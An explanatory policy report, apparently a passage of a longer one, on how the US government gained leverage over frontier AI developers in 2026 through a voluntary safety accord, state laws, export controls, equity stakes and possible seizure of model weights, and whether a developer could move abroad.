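Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI developer xAI is now part of SpaceX. The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

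*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the companies agreed to for their most advanced models. The companies gave no dates at first. On 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, they committed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

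| Layer | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
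| External auditor | Independently assessing whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the other three layers | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is not legally binding and sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or hires a lenient auditor. Each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

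### Whether the companies were free to refuse

Every signatory wants something from the federal government. Nvidia needs licences to sell advanced chips in China, and SpaceX has launch contracts worth billions of dollars with NASA and the Pentagon. Google and Meta have been defendants in federal antitrust cases. Anthropic was in the weakest position, because the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation four days before the ceremony. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum describing Anthropic as a risk, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines.

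This gave the companies reasons to sign regardless of what they thought of the text, but it is not evidence that anyone threatened them. There appears to be no public report of a threat or of a signatory objecting to the terms. The terms were also easy to accept because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety teams and used outside testers, and California already required large developers to publish their safety procedures. Signing might also have benefited the companies if it made binding rules less likely.

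Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models and sell a great deal to the government. If the White House asked them to sign and they declined without being penalized, the six companies that signed were probably free to decline too. If it did not ask them, their absence is not evidence of whether the six had a choice.

Companies' dealings with Britain are a useful comparison because the British government has far less to offer them or withhold from them. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI's refusal did not last, and on 1 December the institute published tests of two of the company's newest models. Anthropic had meanwhile promised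 Washington earlier access to its models, staff to work beside government testers and computing power for government research, all on the day Commerce lifted the export controls. Some of these promises continued older work, but the timing makes it hard to call them entirely voluntary.

The accord is a poor test of government control because nobody has shown that the companies wanted to refuse it. It could become a better test in 2027 if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that a company is about to release. The company could legally release the model anyway, and officials would have to decide whether to use export controls or contracts to stop it.

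### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is milder than the other two bills in that it would set no binding federal safety standards. Companies can now release a model unless officials find a way to stop them, but the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require them to get approval first. Officials could then delay a release by not deciding, much as China's regulators can by not acting on a registration.

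The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, a little like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants. Today's testers see a model when the company chooses to share it. Evaluators on the premises might also see dangerous abilities appear during training and models that a company uses internally but never releases. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would extend its power from products to research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months.

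A law of this kind would give officials more power than they have now, but it could also restrain them. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. The law could require officials to state their evidence and let the company appeal, and companies would at least know in advance who decides.

Any proposal that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. To become law, a proposal would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. At the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

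### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

The binding American rules come from the states. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model they release above that computing threshold. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers.

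The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, outside assessments and cybersecurity, but the company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own protections. California cannot forbid a release, but it can seek a fine of up to $1 million if the company breaks its own framework. A developer that promised in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without certain protections would therefore violate state law if it did, unless it first changed the framework and published the change and its reasons. The computing threshold is another weakness, because a company that finds a more efficient training method could release a very capable model without the report.

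New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

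In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after the accord's signatories are supposed to have auditors. Both Illinois and foreign companies would then have a legal duty to be audited, whereas the accord relies on a promise.

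A $1 million fine would not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the laws probably matter more for the evidence they produce. A company that has reported an incident, or published a promise it did not keep, is easier to sue and easier for Congress to question. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the three laws remain binding unless a court or Congress overrides them.

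### How companies influence the government

AI companies and their leaders spend heavily on politics. Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to elect Trump. In 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

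Two groups now fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose main backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, favours light federal rules and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Public First Action supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, and received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026.

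People also move between the industry and the government. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the AI task force, used to be managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from the AI data company Scale AI, and Emil Michael was a senior executive at Uber. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives reserve officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. Anthropic recruited in the other direction, hiring Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the expert report that shaped California's law, as its chief global affairs officer.

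Donations and past jobs show access, but it is much harder to show that they changed a decision. The best example of possible influence is the June executive order. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly just heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its release to other partners. The final order cut this to 30 days, according to a comparison of the texts in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing, so the companies seem to have won a shorter version of a review they could already decline.

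Companies can also prompt government action against one another, intentionally or not. The controls on Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon told Fox Business that governments often ask it for advice about security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

Political spending has not exempted either leading developer from government intervention. OpenAI, whose president was among Trump's largest donors, still had to hold back GPT-5.6 for two weeks after a government request. Anthropic, which had funded the other side and sued the government, received a legal order and had to withdraw a product already on sale. The reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could explain the harsher treatment, but so could politics, and the government has not published the documents that might settle the question.

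## Intel, Nvidia and the prospect of a government takeover

Federal officials put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI without owning any part of either company, but they had already gone further with makers of AI chips. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of almost 10% in Intel and asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of their revenue from sales in China. None of the three is a frontier AI company, but the deals set a precedent, and by June 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were talking about public stakes in AI developers.

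### The Intel stake

In early August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over Tan's past investments in Chinese companies. Trump changed course after the two men met (Built In, 2025), and on 22 August he announced that the government would become a shareholder in Intel. Trump said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion (Michigan Public, *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, 2025).

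Under the terms Intel published, the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. The price of $20.47 a share was below the market price. The money came from existing funding: $5.7 billion in grants already promised to Intel under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. In return for the shares, the government also dropped the profit-sharing and repayment conditions on $2.2 billion of earlier grants to Intel.

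The stake gives officials few formal powers. They have no board seat or special right to information, and they must vote with Intel's board on most matters. The main exception is a warrant, a right to buy another 5 percent of the shares at $20 each, which the government can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. By June 2026 Intel's shares had risen about fourfold since the purchase, according to NOTUS' *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. At that price, using the warrant would cost Intel's other shareholders billions of dollars, which gives the company a strong reason not to sell its factories.

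The government had most of its leverage over Intel before it owned any shares, because it was holding $5.7 billion that Intel needed and the president was calling for the chief executive's removal. It is less clear that Intel was forced into the deal, since Tan praised it publicly and the only account of him giving in comes from Trump. The deal's legal basis was also uncertain, and Intel warned investors that Congress, a court or the executive branch might find the transaction "unauthorized, void or voidable". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which the administration takes shares in exchange for federal money that originally had no such condition.

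### Export licences as leverage

Nvidia had no government grants to lose, but the government could decide whether it sold its best chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, can require a licence by publishing a rule that applies to all exporters. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a licence for a particular export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The company must then stop those sales until it gets the licence. Officials can refuse the application, attach conditions or take a long time to answer.

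Nvidia and AMD received such letters in April 2025, covering Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that no longer had buyers. According to Sun (2026), Chinese customers had ordered AMD's chips early in 2025, but AMD could not ship them until the fourth quarter, after it got a licence. Suing would probably have taken longer, and licensing decisions are hard to challenge in court.

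A licence requirement gives officials more leverage over a company that depends heavily on foreign customers. Nvidia could forgo its sales to customers based in China and Hong Kong, who accounted for about 8 percent of its revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. An AI developer might be more vulnerable because it serves domestic and foreign users through the same systems. When the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Anthropic lost its American customers for those models too.

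It is still unsettled whether a developer "exports" a model by letting a foreigner use it. The rules treat giving a foreign national in the United States controlled technology as an export to that person's country, but a user who types a question never receives the model's parameters. The government's best counterargument is probably that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the same rules let companies share a finished program with foreign nationals in the United States even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code.

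### What Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay

In August 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia and AMD sell the H20 and MI308 in China if they gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. He said he had first asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent. Nvidia had said it would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20 chips in a single quarter without the restrictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that a 15 percent share of those sales would have given the government about $1.1 billion.

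Lawyers raised two objections. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax as it applied to exported goods. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits fees for submitting or processing a licence application. An agreement to pay might be neither a tax nor a fee if the company were free to refuse, but a company has little freedom to refuse if it cannot sell without paying. One former official called the legal authority "murky, even if these are side deals", in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The White House said it was still working out the legality, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality*.

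No court properly tested these objections. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to sue, but they wanted the licences. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), House members asked the administration to explain the constitutional basis.

The deal seems to have raised little money. According to Game Industry Library's summary of its accounts, Nvidia had earned about $50 million from H20 chips sold under licence by late October 2025. Fifteen percent of that is $7.5 million. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308 chips to China in the fourth quarter, which would imply a payment of about $58 million. Neither company appears to have disclosed what it paid, if anything.

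When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, he asked for a 25 percent cut, and this time the administration found a different way to collect it. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import them for testing, and a proclamation issued the same week put a 25 percent tariff on such imports. Importers normally get some duties back when they re-export goods, but The National Law Review notes that the proclamation rules this out.

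The constitutional ban covers taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports is much easier to defend. After congressional investigators interviewed Nvidia's general counsel on 2 December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks described how the change came about. According to Meeks, the lawyer said he had warned the company that there was no legal basis for handing over its profits, and that Trump had negotiated the government's share with Huang personally. The administration then came up with the tariff. This is one Democratic lawmaker's version, reported in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026), but it fits the order of events.

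Nvidia said it could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, so it would have owed about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. Washington had not changed its policy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

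Nvidia accepted Washington's terms and no court reviewed them, but their value depended on Beijing. Charging for licences may also have weakened the export controls. A payment does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China, and the prospect of revenue gives officials a reason to approve sales. The head of the licensing bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, though he may only have been carrying out the president's policy.

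### Proposals for a public stake in AI developers

OpenAI was the first leading developer known to have suggested government ownership. CNBC reported, according to SiliconANGLE, that by June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year, and that OpenAI would have donated the shares. That April, Altman proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in growth from AI.

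On 2 June Sanders announced a much larger plan. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that the wealth it creates should therefore benefit everyone. Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

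Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote them to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

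In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and wanted other American AI companies to do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The report came days after OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, so the company had a reason to seek goodwill, although Altman had raised the idea long before.

| | Intel deal | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
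|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | 9.9% | 5% | 50% |
| What the company receives | $8.9 billion, already awarded for other purposes | No payment reported | No payment |
| Who decides how to vote the shares | Intel's board, on most matters | Not reported | A public commission |
| Companies covered | Intel | OpenAI, and any rivals that agree | AI companies with sales above $200 million |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | No agreement announced | Not law |

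A donated 5 percent stake would give officials little control unless it carried special rights, like the golden shares the Chinese state holds in some internet companies. With half the votes, officials could block any ordinary resolution and, if the other shareholders were divided, usually choose the board.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. Policy analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The value of the shares the public would receive is also uncertain. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal projections that Lichtenberg cites. Sanders's office says the companies, rather than the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but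 the fund would still shrink along with other shareholders' holdings, which would reduce the annual payments.

### The steel seizure case

All of these proposals depend on a company's consent or an act of Congress. A president who had neither would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons. On 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills, but on the government's behalf.

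The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. No statute authorised the seizure, and the majority held that the president's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

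Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act. When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had provided other ways to handle labour disputes and in 1947 had considered and rejected a general power to seize factories.

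The Fifth Amendment also limits takeovers by requiring the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even if the seizure is lawful and temporary. The government took over a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it pay for losses the owner suffered as a result.

### Seizing a model's weights

Suppose a developer refuses to supply its newest model to the Pentagon, and the president orders officials to copy the model's weights (its trained parameters) from the company's data centre.

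The government's lawyers would first look for a statute that authorises a takeover. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is more promising. It lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces' exclusive use, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them, in return for fair compensation. Nobody has established that model weights count as an article or that a data centre counts as a plant. The data centre might also belong to a cloud provider that had not refused an order.

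If a court accepted that statute, the order would fall into Jackson's first category and would probably survive, at least on the question of presidential power. Otherwise, the government would argue that Congress had never addressed model weights, which would put the order in the second category. The company would reply that Congress had let the requisition power lapse and limited the seizure powers it kept, so the order belonged in the third. The company has the better argument in peacetime, but judges tend to defer to the president in an emergency. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed President Reagan to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran although no statute clearly authorised this, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements by presidents and the claimants could go to an international tribunal instead.

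The company would also need a judge to block the order before officials carried it out. Truman could return the steel mills, but a court cannot easily make sure that the government has deleted every copy of a file or forgotten what it learned from one.

If the seizure was lawful, the remaining dispute would be over compensation. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which would help the company, since weights are valuable largely because competitors do not have them. The government might answer that the company had lost very little because it still had its own copy and all its customers. If officials leaked the weights or gave them to a rival, the government could owe many billions of dollars. A claim could take years and would not stop the seizure.

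Even then, officials would have only the model that existed on the day they copied it. They would still need chips to run it and engineers to improve it, and they could not order the company's researchers to stay.

These limits restrain the president much more than Congress. If a law authorised the seizure, the steel case would no longer be an obstacle, and only the duty to pay would remain. Sanders's bill is apparently meant to avoid that duty too, because courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking. The companies would probably argue that a demand for half their shares is still a taking, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

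### Two forecasts

The best-known argument that Washington will take over frontier AI is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and then to improve themselves rapidly until they far exceeded human abilities. He argued that whoever had such systems first would gain a decisive military advantage, that private companies could not protect them from Chinese spies, and that the United States would not leave such important weapons to a chief executive. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote. He therefore predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

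Aschenbrenner did not think this required formal nationalization. He imagined that leading companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to join forces under government direction, somewhat as defence contractors work for the Pentagon. Several hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide enormous funding.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his timetable and on the claim that only direct government control could provide enough security. Officials could instead require companies to meet strict security standards and inspect them. A government project might also set research back if the best engineers refused to join. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would not tolerate an American project seeking permanent superiority, and might sabotage it. A government that alone controlled such powerful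 systems could also endanger its own citizens, though Aschenbrenner thought established checks on the military made a government safer than a private company.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, made the main alternative forecast in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). It expected officials to respond to each new security concern with limited measures, such as oversight, security requirements and restrictions on who may use a model, and to add stronger ones as the danger grew. These measures could get officials most of what they wanted without the cost and legal trouble of owning the companies. The forecast is hard to disprove, because almost any new regulation would count in its favour. It also assumes that dangers will appear slowly enough for officials to respond in steps. After a sudden disaster, Congress might prefer a takeover.

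By early December 2026, national security officials had become closely involved with frontier models, as Aschenbrenner predicted. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of the models, and the Commerce Department has treated two as controlled exports. But the companies have not merged, there is no public evidence that their researchers have moved to a government site, and Congress has not funded a project on the scale he described. His deadline has not passed, so these predictions could still come true.

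The forecast of gradual government control has been more accurate so far. Officials gained early access to models, influenced who could use them and took a stake in a major chipmaker without owning a frontier developer. But control has not increased steadily, as Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days.

Both forecasts started from national security, whereas Trump and Sanders argued for public ownership mostly on the basis of who should profit from AI. Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, told fellow executives in June 2026 that "people who want to nationalize" the leading developers had momentum, and blamed companies that boasted of replacing workers with AI. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits neither forecast well, because officials excluded a leading developer from military work instead of drawing it closer to the state.

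## Whether an American AI company could leave the country

An American AI company that objects to federal demands could try to move abroad, as Manus tried to leave China. None of the leading American developers appears to have tried. Moving the parent company would mainly involve votes and taxes, but it would be far harder to move the researchers, computers and models. American officials would keep most of their power over whatever stayed behind.

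### Registration

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares on Nasdaq, shows who would have to agree to a move abroad. A single special share will give the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects most of the directors.

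Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a conversion into a foreign company. Anthropic's founders could win the shareholder vote, but they would also need approval from directors whom the trust had chosen. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Business partners hold most of the company's non-voting shares and would have to rely on their contracts if they objected.

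Registering abroad would change which courts hear shareholders' disputes, but American officials would keep their authority over staff, servers and customers in the United States. The move might also weaken the company in court. Anthropic won its case before Judge Lin largely on First Amendment grounds, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American subsidiary would keep its own rights, but a parent in London might be unable to sue if the government punished it for its own speech. The Pentagon also requires a company with foreign owners to limit their influence before it can do classified work.

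### The tax rule on moving a parent abroad

American companies used to reduce their tax by placing a new parent in a country such as Bermuda above the existing business, a move called an inversion. In 2004 Congress restricted this with section 7874 of the tax code. IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2018) sets out when the section applies:

- a foreign company acquires substantially all of the American company's property;
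- the American company's former shareholders receive at least 60 percent of the foreign company in return for their old shares; and
- the combined group has no substantial business activities in the new parent's home country.

If the company's former shareholders own 80 percent or more of the new foreign parent, the United States taxes the parent as an American company. If they own between 60 and 80 percent, it treats the parent as foreign but removes some of the tax benefits of moving.

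Alder is a hypothetical American developer worth $900 billion that wants a British parent company. It can swap its shares for those of an empty British company, or combine with an existing British business by exchanging shares.

| Value of the British business | Portion held by Alder's former shareholders | How the United States taxes the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an empty company) | 100% | As an American company |
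| $150 billion | 900 ÷ 1,050 = 85.7% | As an American company |
| $300 billion | 900 ÷ 1,200 = 75% | As a foreign company, with fewer tax benefits |
| $700 billion | 900 ÷ 1,600 = 56.3% | As a foreign company; section 7874 does not apply |

Alder would need a partner worth more than $225 billion to get below 80 percent, and one worth more than $600 billion to get below 60 percent. Very few companies outside the United States are that large. Selling new shares in London as part of the move would not help, because *Internal Revenue Code § 7874* (2011) excludes shares sold in a related public offering from the calculation. The 2018 regulations also limit the use of a partner that holds mostly cash and other passive assets.

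Alder could escape the rule if it already had a substantial business in Britain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Inversions*, this means having at least 25 percent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income there. AI News reported that Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain in spring 2026. That was far less than a quarter of its staff.

If the British company were so large that its owners ended up controlling Alder, the deal would be a foreign takeover, and the president could block it after a CFIUS review. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, although Japan is a close ally. President Trump allowed the purchase that June, after the companies agreed to give the government a golden share. That share lets the president veto moving U.S. Steel's headquarters out of Pittsburgh or its registration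 out of the United States. Officials could ask for the same veto over an AI company.

Alder's American shareholders might also owe tax on their gains when they exchanged their shares, even though they received no cash. Congress could also tighten the rule if a famous company tried to leave. The Biden administration proposed treating a company as American if its former US shareholders kept more than 50 percent of its shares, or if its managers still ran it from the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*.

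### Export rules on weights, chips and knowledge

An AI company's most valuable property is its models' weights, and no published rule now applies specifically to them. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration formally removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

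According to Harvard Law Review, model weights probably still count as "technology" under the general export rules. The letter that ended the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 removed the licence requirement for all exports of those models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So Anthropic could apparently copy the models' weights to a London data centre today, but the Commerce Department could restore the requirement as soon as it learned of the plan.

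The government's legal position would be stronger than in June 2026, because sending weights abroad is plainly an export. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could also publish technical criteria and control every model that met them. The rules generally exempt published software, so a company could take an open-weight model anywhere, but its competitors would have it too.

Chips are easier to obtain in some countries than in others. American rules apply worldwide to advanced chips made with American technology, including those made in Taiwan, but Britain and France can generally import them without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a new licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It exempts companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent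 is, as long as they meet reporting requirements. An American developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose this exemption and need the Commerce Department's permission for new chips there.

Officials have the least power over what engineers know. General expertise in training models does not appear to be on the control list. An engineer can resign and take a job in Paris, but may not take the company's confidential files. The United States has nothing like the travel approvals that China reportedly requires of leading AI staff. But it can restrict some work that Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Americans who support advanced chip production in China, and within days American equipment makers were withdrawing staff from Chinese plants.

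### What Anthropic's filing shows about its dependence

Anthropic's contracts for computing power tie it more firmly to the United States than its registration does. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company had $895.4 billion of compute commitments by November 2026 and quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand, roughly 15 percent of its commitments.

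A new parent company in London would not cancel these contracts. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so a move that frightened them away could leave it unable to pay. Claude runs on chips designed by three American companies, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Amazon has also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

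Anthropic also warns investors about the government in its IPO prospectus. The risk factors include the Pentagon dispute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and the possibility that officials' attitudes will damage its relations with customers (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*). Future rules might restrict which China-linked customers it can serve and where it can deploy its models, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary on the filing.

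Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence of what they expect. But some of these risks had already occurred in Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

### Britain's offer to Anthropic

In spring 2026, British officials tried to take advantage of the Pentagon dispute. The science and technology department drew up proposals for Anthropic that included a larger office and a second stock market listing in London, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The prime minister's office supported the plan, and officials intended to present it to Dario Amodei when he visited in late May. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak had become an adviser to Anthropic in 2025.

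The reported proposals did not include moving the headquarters. A London listing would have given British investors easier access to the shares but left the parent company in Delaware. The listing does not seem to have happened. Anthropic said in its October filing that it had applied to list on Nasdaq, and there is no public sign of a London application. The offer also gave Britain little influence over the company, which was reportedly withholding new models from British government testers by September.

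### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but its parent company is American. Google bought DeepMind, then a British start-up, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and British ministers did not intervene. The founders reportedly made Google promise not to use their technology for military purposes. The Wall Street Journal reported that they later spent years seeking more legal independence for DeepMind, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

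Britain had no power to enforce the military promise because it was private. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, about a year before its reported classified agreement with the Pentagon.

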